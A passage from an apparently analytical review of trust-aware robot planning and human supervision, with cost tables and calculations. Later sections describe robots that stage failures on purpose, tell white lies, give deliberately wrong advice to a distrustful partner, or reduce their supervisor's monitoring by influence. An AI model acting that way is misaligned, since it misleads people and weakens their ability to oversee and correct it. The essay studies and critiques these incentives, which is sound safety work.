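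|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Always optimal | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Random | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Always explicable | 0.88 | graph only |

Two of the predictions are surprisingly good, especially the one for the trust-aware robot, whose participants contributed no data to the monitoring rates. The prediction for the random robot is badly wrong. The model predicts that people will trust it more than the trust-aware robot, because it still follows the explicable plan half the time at the highest levels, but in the experiment they trusted it less.

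The excluded participants don't seem to explain this. If the remaining people watched more often, at rates of 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.5, the predicted score would still be higher for the random robot (0.70) than for the trust-aware one (0.61). A more likely explanation is that one explicable plan doesn't make up for one strange plan, although the model assumes it does. The questionnaire may also contribute, since one of its four questions is about how predictable the robot is, and a robot that switches plans at random is hard to predict.

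### Which robots to compare

The three comparison robots in the grid-map study never respond to their supervisor. If the trust-aware robot does better, it could be because it measures trust, or just because it starts with explicable (normal-looking) plans and later switches to optimal (shorter) ones. Separating these explanations requires a comparison robot that makes the same switch after a fixed number of tasks.

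The meta-MDP can estimate how well such a robot would do. Suppose the robot makes ten coffee runs, at the usual costs of 12 for the explicable plan, 6 for the optimal plan and 17 for a stopped run. The supervisor starts at the lowest trust level, and the trust-aware robot follows the explicable plan at levels 1 to 3.

| Rule | Expected cost of ten runs |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 131 |
| Always explicable | 120 |
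| Random | 116 |
| Explicable three times, then optimal | 105 |
| The same, plus one explicable plan after each stop | 100 |
| Trust-aware | 100 |

Compared with the always-explicable robot, the fixed switch achieves about three-quarters of the trust-aware robot's saving. It achieves the full saving when a single response to being stopped is added. Under the meta-MDP's transition rule, the robot can work out the trust level by counting explicable plans, unwatched runs and stops, so a questionnaire would give it no further information about trust.

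Real supervisors are less regular, and measuring their trust may well help. Testing the last two robots in the table with real people would show whether it does. Over ten tasks, the fixed switch would be harder to tell apart from the trust-aware robot, because their expected costs differ by only 5%. A longer series would make the difference easier to detect, because the fixed switch cannot recover lost trust. Its average cost would eventually rise to about 12.1 per task, compared with 9.2 for the trust-aware robot.

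The table-clearing and object-collecting experiments also did not compare their robots with one that follows a simple fixed rule. But Mangalindan and colleagues used a fairer comparison than most, because they calculated the best policy for a robot that ignores trust.

Predictions of people's behaviour need simple baselines too. In *MILE* (2025), ten people watched a real robot and took over when they wanted to, and a model predicted when they would. People intervened about 30% to 40% of the time, so a program that always predicts "no intervention" would be right 60% to 70% of the time, and a model with 65% accuracy might be no better. The *MILE* model beat both this program and a neural network trained on earlier data.

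A new version of the grid-map study should also give every group the same tasks in the same order. It should keep all participants in the main analysis and report how often they watched the robot, how often they stopped it and how many goals it reached.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers measure trust in many ways, which makes experiments hard to compare. According to the review *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% of the studies it covers used custom questions, 20.6% used validated questionnaires, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. Naderi and colleagues say questionnaires are popular because they are inexpensive, easy to repeat and well documented. Physiological signals are harder to interpret because their relationship with trust is complex.

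Even two validated trust questionnaires can give different results. Heron and Lau measured "experienced trust", which covered reactions such as feeling uneasy when the robot moved, and "perceived trust", which covered judgements such as how often the robot was reliable. As communication got worse, the responsive robot's advantage in experienced trust appeared to shrink while its advantage in perceived trust hardly changed, but both estimates were very uncertain. One questionnaire also used a slider for answers, while the other used fixed choices.

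Neither overall trust score was significantly related to how well people solved the puzzles. The 24 people in the main analysis averaged 66% accuracy with the responsive robot and 60% with the other, but the difference was not significant. A designer who looked only at the trust scores would have overestimated how much the responsive robot helped.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people received advice from an AI system and rated their trust in it. *Adjust for Trust* grouped all the interactions by trust rating and then correlated the group averages. The correlation between trust and how often people accepted the advice was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so it can make a weak relationship look almost perfect. These results may therefore be compatible with the low correlations that Patton and Wickens found between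 trust and dependence. A robot has to predict what one supervisor will do, and the correlation between averages is a poor guide to that.

Mangalindan and colleagues compared people's trust in the robot with how much they said they had relied on it. On scales from 0 to 10, typical reliance was about 3.3 plus 0.63 times trust. Nobody rated their trust below 3, so the data don't cover very distrustful supervisors, for whom the choice of plan may matter most.

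Behavioural measures don't show whether the person was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. It distinguishes relying on the system from relying on it appropriately, which means accepting its advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. A person can trust the system highly or agree with it often without being able to do this.

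The grid-map game can't measure appropriate reliance because the robot's map was always correct. Stopping the robot was always a mistake, so a participant who never looked would have earned the maximum score. If the robot sometimes failed, researchers could distinguish good judgement from indifference.

In most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, participants make their own decision first, then see the advice and can change their minds. This shows whether the advice changed their decision. In an experiment on robot supervision, researchers could similarly pause an odd plan, ask participants whether they would stop it, give an explanation and ask again.

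### From simulation to real robots

Zahedi and Sreedharan chose the trust-aware robot's policy because it performed best under most settings in their ablations. The ablations couldn't show whether people would behave as modeled.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* tested the same lane-merging controller in several ways, which shows what different methods add. The first tests used simulated drivers, with 30 series of 20 merges for each controller. An ablation found that predictability, not a reputation for yielding, led these drivers to take advantage of the robot. The simulated driver advanced about as far with a predictable, assertive version (1,963) as with the predictable, yielding version (1,958), but only 1,534 with the unpredictable version.

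Simulated people make such comparisons inexpensive, but they partly behave as their designers expect. BAIT made its test harder by having simulated drivers suddenly change strategy, which the robot's model did not account for. However, the drivers updated their beliefs about the robot with the same formula that the robot used to estimate those beliefs, so the simulation and the robot still shared an important assumption.

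In the next test, 30 people used a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. This was the first test that could measure trust. The median trust rating out of 7 was 5 for the yielding version, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for one that switched between them. Simulated drivers had advanced significantly further against the switching version than against the unpredictable one, but real people showed no significant difference. All three controllers were versions of BAIT, so the test included no competing method.

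Finally, the switching version ran on a real vehicle and merged in front of a human driver. This showed that the software was fast enough and that the manoeuvre worked outside a simulator. The test couldn't show that people trusted the real car as they had trusted the simulated one, because it had no second controller or trust ratings.

Online video studies can reach far more people than laboratory studies, and their results sometimes hold with real robots. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 385 people first-person videos of a robot that needed help with a door. They then repeated the study with 26 people and a real robot, using two of the four original behaviours, and confirmed the findings on how socially intelligent the robot seemed and how willing people were to help it. This is encouraging for using videos to study first impressions, but supervising a robot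 over many tasks also depends on what people do when they can look away or stop it.

Physical presence can also lower trust. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compares an online study with a physical one in which people handled wires and followed spoken instructions. People found the system about equally helpful in both, but on average they rated its trustworthiness and competence 5.74 online and 4.87 in person. These were separate studies, so the difference may not come from the setting alone. According to *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), recent meta-analyses find that such differences can be small and depend on the context.

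*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison for the trust layer. Its 28 participants guarded computer servers in two buildings with the help of patrolling robots. Half worked in the real buildings and half in a screen-based copy with matching robot speeds and routes. The robots sent an alert when they detected an intruder, and participants had to get to the server to stop the attack.

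Trust and performance did not differ significantly between the two settings, but with 14 people in each, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. People behaved quite differently in the two settings. In the real buildings, most stayed in the monitoring room and preferred to check the video feeds themselves, and one participant called the robots "glorified security cameras". In the virtual buildings, people were more likely to patrol, and they based their trust on whether the alerts were accurate. The evidence for these differences comes from interviews and from what participants said while working, and the researchers who analysed it knew each person's setting.

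The same trust score may therefore go with different monitoring rates in a simulator and in a workplace. Dallas and colleagues did not estimate monitoring rates, but their results are a good reason to measure them again wherever the robot will work. For a single coffee run, the robot should switch plans at a monitoring rate of about 55%. If the rate were 50% in a simulator and 60% in a real building, the robot's choice would change, even with the same trust score in both places.

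Real robots also fail in ways that scripted experiments leave out. In many studies of trust, a hidden operator controls the robot or the robot follows a script, so the researchers can prevent misunderstandings. Heron and Lau's robot ran without an operator, and communication broke down badly in 5 of 29 sessions. A trust layer trained on scripted sessions would have no data on supervisors in this situation.

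## When the supervisor trusts the robot too much

The meta-MDP leaves out robot failures. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's model of its task is correct, so any plan it finds will reach the goal unless someone stops it. On that assumption, the robot can safely seek the supervisor's complete trust, because nothing terrible can happen when the supervisor isn't watching. They acknowledge that the assumption won't always hold.

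Suppose builders have taken up the floor of a corridor that the coffee robot's map still shows as clear. The supervisor's map marks the corridor as closed. The robot's optimal route now leads into the hole, and the only warning is that the route looks impossible to anyone watching.

An explicable plan offers some protection here. The supervisor expects it because it works in their own model as well as the robot's, so it fails only if both models are wrong about it. An explained plan lacks this protection, even though it counts as explicable in the meta-MDP, because the explanation comes from the robot's model. If that model wrongly shows a corridor as open, the explanation passes the error on to the supervisor.

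Supervisors who trust the robot more are also more likely to miss its failures, because they watch it less. At the monitoring rates from the grid-map game, a supervisor of the trust-aware robot would eventually watch about a third of its optimal plans, while one who stayed at the lowest trust level would watch 72%. The transition rule raises trust after every unwatched task, on the assumption that the robot succeeded. Participants in the game learned after each round whether the robot had succeeded, but a supervisor on Mars might not find out for weeks that a rover had sampled the wrong spot.

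### Automation bias

Automation bias and automation complacency are each enough to defeat oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions over contrary information, even when that information is correct. A biased supervisor would watch the robot enter the closed corridor and assume that their own map was out of date. Automation complacency is the related tendency to stop checking a system that seems reliable. A complacent supervisor would be labelling images and not notice the robot driving into the hole.

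People trusted machines too much even before robots could plan. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes early studies in which people followed computer advice that was clearly incorrect or irrelevant. It also cites Knee and Schryver, who traced misplaced trust partly to machines that perform reliably at tasks the operator doesn't fully understand. That description fits a robot that has a good record but takes routes its supervisor finds odd.

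*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) studied what happens when a family healthcare robot contradicts a person's memory. Participants were more likely to side with the robot, and most often explained the disagreement by saying that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) is about hazards that AI models could report but leave out. It predicts that people will not challenge these omissions because they pay less attention to a system that scores well.

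### Charging the robot for failures nobody sees

Zahedi and Sreedharan suggest giving the robot some doubt about its own model. The doubt may be genuine, for example if the robot learned the model from data, or a designer may add it on purpose. They compare this to the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. The trust-aware robot would plan for a small chance of failing while nobody watches. Such a failure would bring a large penalty and a rapid loss of trust.

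They don't say how large the penalty should be, but the earlier four-level example gives an idea. Its discount factor is 0.5 and a stopped run costs 20. Let $L$ be the expected loss from an unwatched optimal plan, which is the chance of failure times the damage. A 2% chance of damage worth 1,000, for instance, gives $L=20$. Assume that explicable plans are safe and that a supervisor who watches an optimal plan always stops it in time. At level 3, where the supervisor leaves 47.7% of tasks unwatched, the total costs are then

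$$\text{optimal: } 14.276+0.477L+0.5\,(0.477\,V_4+0.523\,V_2)$$
$$\text{explicable: } 17+0.5\,V_4$$

The two are equal when

$$0.477L=2.724+0.2615\,(V_4-V_2).$$

The future costs $V_4$ and $V_2$ also depend on $L$. The robot keeps the optimal plan at level 4, because the explicable route there costs 500, so

$$V_4=19.233+0.767L+0.5\,(0.767\,V_4+0.233\,V_3).$$

At the switching point, $V_3=17+0.5V_4$ and $V_2=12+0.5V_3$. Solving these equations gives $V_4\approx38.0+1.374L$ and $V_2\approx30.0+0.343L$. The condition becomes $0.477L\approx4.816+0.269L$, so $L\approx23.2$. With damage worth 1,000, the robot returns to the explicable plan at level 3 if its estimated chance of failure exceeds about 2.3%.

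A robot that considered only the current task would switch much sooner, at $L\approx5.7$. Looking ahead delays the switch because an explicable plan is certain to take the robot to level 4, where it will follow a risky plan that the supervisor probably won't watch.

The repair has an awkward side effect. When the robot becomes explicable at level 3, it spends more of its time at level 4, and the share of all tasks in which it follows an optimal plan unwatched rises from 57% to 62% in the long run. It would give up the optimal plan at level 4 only if $L$ exceeded about 700. This threshold is high mostly because of the route that costs 500. If every task were the coffee run, with a cost of 17 for a stopped run, the robot would be explicable at every level once $L$ exceeded about 4.5.

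The proposed loss of trust can also backfire when higher trust brings harder tasks. In the original example, the expected total cost rose with trust, so a failure that sent the supervisor from level 3 to level 1 instead of level 4 would lower the robot's discounted cost by about 7.7. If the task were the coffee run at every level, the same fall would raise that cost by about 2.7, as the designer intends.

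None of this works unless the robot accurately estimates its own chance of error. Suppose a failure does damage worth 500, and the robot estimates the chance of failure at 1% when it is really 10%. It plans with $L=5$ and keeps the optimal plan at level 3, although the true value of $L$ is 50. Its real expected cost from that level is about 77, compared with 70 if it had switched. A robot with an inaccurate map will often also misjudge the map's reliability.

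Experience won't correct the estimate if nobody notices the failures, so someone has to check finished tasks. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 2.3%, a supervisor would need about 130 checks in a row without a failure.

### Appropriate trust

Zahedi and colleagues define the level of trust that a robot should aim for. For a specific expectation $C$, such as "the robot will stack the heavy block", trust is appropriate when

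$$\sum_{M}P(C\mid M)\,P(M)=P(C^R\mid\mathcal{M}^R).$$

The left side is the person's estimate, from the belief-based rule for trust, of the probability that the robot meets the expectation. The right side is the actual probability. In the earlier block-stacking example, one success raised the person's estimate to 0.82. If the robot is the strong kind, which succeeds 90% of the time, the person now trusts it slightly too little. If it is the weak kind, which succeeds 10% of the time, and it got lucky, the person trusts it far too much.

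The right side of the equation is weak because it depends on the robot's model of itself. In the corridor example, that model gives the route a 100% chance of success, so a supervisor who is certain the route will work satisfies the equation, and the robot still falls into the hole. For a supervised robot, the right side should be the real success rate, which someone has to measure.

Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and note that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. In the grid-map game, a supervisor should label images whenever the robot's chance of success is above 60%. A supervisor who estimates the chance at 90% when it is really 70% trusts the robot too much but still makes the right choice. If the chance is really 50%, the same estimate leads to the wrong choice and lowers their score by an average of 25 points per round.

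### Failing on purpose

When trust is too high, a robot could try to lower it. Chen and colleagues explored this in a simulated version of their table-clearing task, in which the robot failed with the wine glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose with any object. They reduced the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

The best policy began with the can to gauge the person's trust. If the person intervened, their trust was already low, so the robot went for the glass because they would likely intervene again. If they let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, since those failures carried no penalty, and reached for the glass last. By then, the person trusted the robot so little that they would probably take the glass themselves.

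Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising trust can hurt performance when robots fail. The difference is statistically significant, but with so many runs even a tiny difference would be. Judging from the reported statistics, scores on individual runs had a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, so the 0.29-point gap is rather small.

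The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of deliberate failure itself, because the two policies had different objectives. A better baseline would be a robot that maximised points but could not fail on purpose.

Chen and colleagues had their robot arm fail on purpose because it could not speak. A robot that could ask the person to take the glass would do much better. If the person agreed and the robot handled everything else reliably, their joint score could not fall below 0. Even a silent robot could show its limits without failing, as the shopping robot did by hovering over the sweets.

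Deliberate failure also teaches the person that the robot is bad with bottles, which it handles well, when they need to know that it is bad with glasses. Failing on purpose makes sense only in a model with a single level of trust for every object, and Chen and colleagues list that single level as a limitation. Their model also assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Anyone who found out about the staged failures would have good reason to start expecting it.

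Sreedharan and colleagues discuss a similar problem with white lies, such as a false but simple explanation that saves the team time. In a user study they cite, people seemed open to such lies if the team was guaranteed to benefit. A robot can seldom guarantee this because its information may be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people could then judge the robot much more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake.

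### Warning the supervisor instead

A robot can honestly warn of a specific weakness, such as dropping nine wine glasses out of ten, without casting doubt on its handling of bottles. But the evidence that warnings reduce excessive trust is mixed. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In *Who Should I Believe?*, people trusted the healthcare robot too much whether it communicated with low or high transparency.

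Honesty can also raise trust, as it did when the puzzle robot in the study by Tabatabaei and colleagues admitted some of its failures. That helps a robot recover trust it deserves, but when a supervisor trusts the robot too much, the robot needs to tell them about its limits before it fails, preferably with a request to take over.

Warnings still seem better than staged failures, which leave the supervisor with a false belief even when they work. A warning that fails to change the supervisor's behaviour at least leaves them better informed.

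### The incentive to avoid monitoring

At level 3 of the four-level example, each percentage-point drop in the monitoring rate saves the robot 0.12 on an optimal plan, because it is less likely to be stopped. Zahedi and Sreedharan present this as an advantage because a trusted robot can pursue the team's goal "without worrying about the human supervisor monitoring and intervening". But without a penalty for unseen failures, the robot saves just as much when the supervisor ought to be watching. A robot with enough freedom could learn to reduce monitoring by influencing its supervisor instead of doing better work.

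A robot might not need to be competent to win trust. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people trusted an attentive robot although it performed poorly and directly hindered their success. Participants felt that the robot "cared about" them, and some saw its mistakes as humanlike. The meta-MDP can't exploit this because it chooses only among a few kinds of plan, but a robot that learned its behaviour from monitoring rates might.

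*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) shows how manipulation can arise without anyone programming it. In the paper's simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear, which wastes time if there is no threat. The probability that the person follows the advice equals their trust. Otherwise, they either use their own judgement or do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

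If the person falls back on their own judgement, the robot's best policy is to give honest advice. If they tend to do the opposite of what it recommends and their trust is below about 0.5, the best policy is to recommend the wrong action. The person then usually takes the right action and sees that the advice was wrong. This lowers their trust further, which makes them more likely to do the opposite at the next site.

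Guo and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus that started at about 30 points and shrank almost to nothing by the last site. With an accurate robot and a person who tends to do the opposite, the average results were:

| Starting trust | Robot's reward | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission only | −798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | Mission plus bonus | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
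| 0.33 | Mission plus bonus | −833 | 0.35 |

The bonus barely lowered the mission score when trust started high, but lowered it by about 8% when trust started low. The robot received the bonus whenever its advice turned out to be right, although Guo and colleagues call it a trust-seeking reward. This is probably safer than rewarding high trust ratings, which a robot could also get by being likable.

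Few people are likely to reverse a robot's advice so consistently, and this robot lowered trust rather than raising it. Still, the result weakens the claim, often made in reply to the objection, that a robot has no reason to manipulate a supervisor whose goals it shares. Chen and colleagues build shared goals into their model, which rules out the self-interested robot behind the trust boundary. But the robot in the search mission also had only the team's goal, and it misled its partner because doing so raised the team's score.

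The robot could also misjudge how its partner would behave. When it expected a distrustful person to do the opposite of what it recommended, but the person used their own judgement, the team scored −809, compared with −711 when the robot's assumption was correct.

The supervisor can also check at random, at a rate that doesn't depend on trust. If every task is the coffee run, all trust levels are then equally costly, so the robot gains nothing by raising trust and compares only the costs of the current task.

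Random checks also provide the failure rate that the robot needs for planning, but slowly. If a supervisor checks 20% of tasks and the robot fails in 10%, they will see the first failure after about 50 tasks on average. The 130 checks mentioned earlier would take about 650 tasks. Software should probably choose which tasks to check, because a supervisor who trusts the robot will be tempted to skip some. The checks also take up part of the time that trust would have saved, which was the main attraction of trust-aware planning.

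A designer can instead limit the trust that the robot may seek. Williams and colleagues plan a system that would guide a supervisor's trust towards an "appropriate equilibrium". In their model, if performance stays at $P$, trust settles at

$$T=\frac{B\,P+G}{1-A}.$$

Since $A$, $B$ and $G$ describe the supervisor, the system can change this equilibrium only through its performance. If $B$ is positive, the system would have to perform worse to lower trust, which again means failing deliberately.

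More simply, the trust layer could ignore any savings from monitoring below a set rate. If the designer set this floor at 60% for the coffee run, then at the highest trust level the robot would plan as if the supervisor watched 60% of tasks, although the real rate is 23%. The optimal plan would then have an expected cost of 12.6, compared with 12 for the explicable plan, so the robot would keep doing what its supervisor expects, even on tasks the supervisor doesn't watch.

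### Aiming for sufficient trust

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that a team should aim for enough trust to do the job. They call this "trust satisficing" and have search-and-rescue and similar missions in mind. How much trust is enough depends on the situation. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, while people should have more control over an unreliable drone flying near civilians.

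When people trust the robot too little, the team can try to raise that trust, or reduce how much is needed by handing decisions back to people. When people trust the robot beyond its abilities, the robot can give a timely warning about its limits. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission on who is responsible for what and on the conditions for transferring control.

The coffee game shows why the real success rate still matters. Suppose the robot succeeds 75% of the time and its supervisor estimates 70%. The supervisor already trusts it enough to label images instead of watching, so the robot has no reason to seek more trust. With the larger penalty for failure considered earlier, the supervisor would need an estimate of about 82% to stop watching. The robot could reach that level only by persuading the supervisor that it is more reliable than it is, so it should accept being watched.

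The proposal is an outline that nobody has tested as a whole, and one part of it could recreate the incentive problem. Webb and Hunt list closer monitoring and more frequent overrides among the signs of falling trust that could prompt a robot to repair it. But a supervisor may be watching more closely because they have noticed something wrong. A robot that responded by trying to regain their trust would undermine the oversight it needed. It would be safer for the robot to report what it is doing and how sure it is, and let the supervisor decide whether to keep watching.
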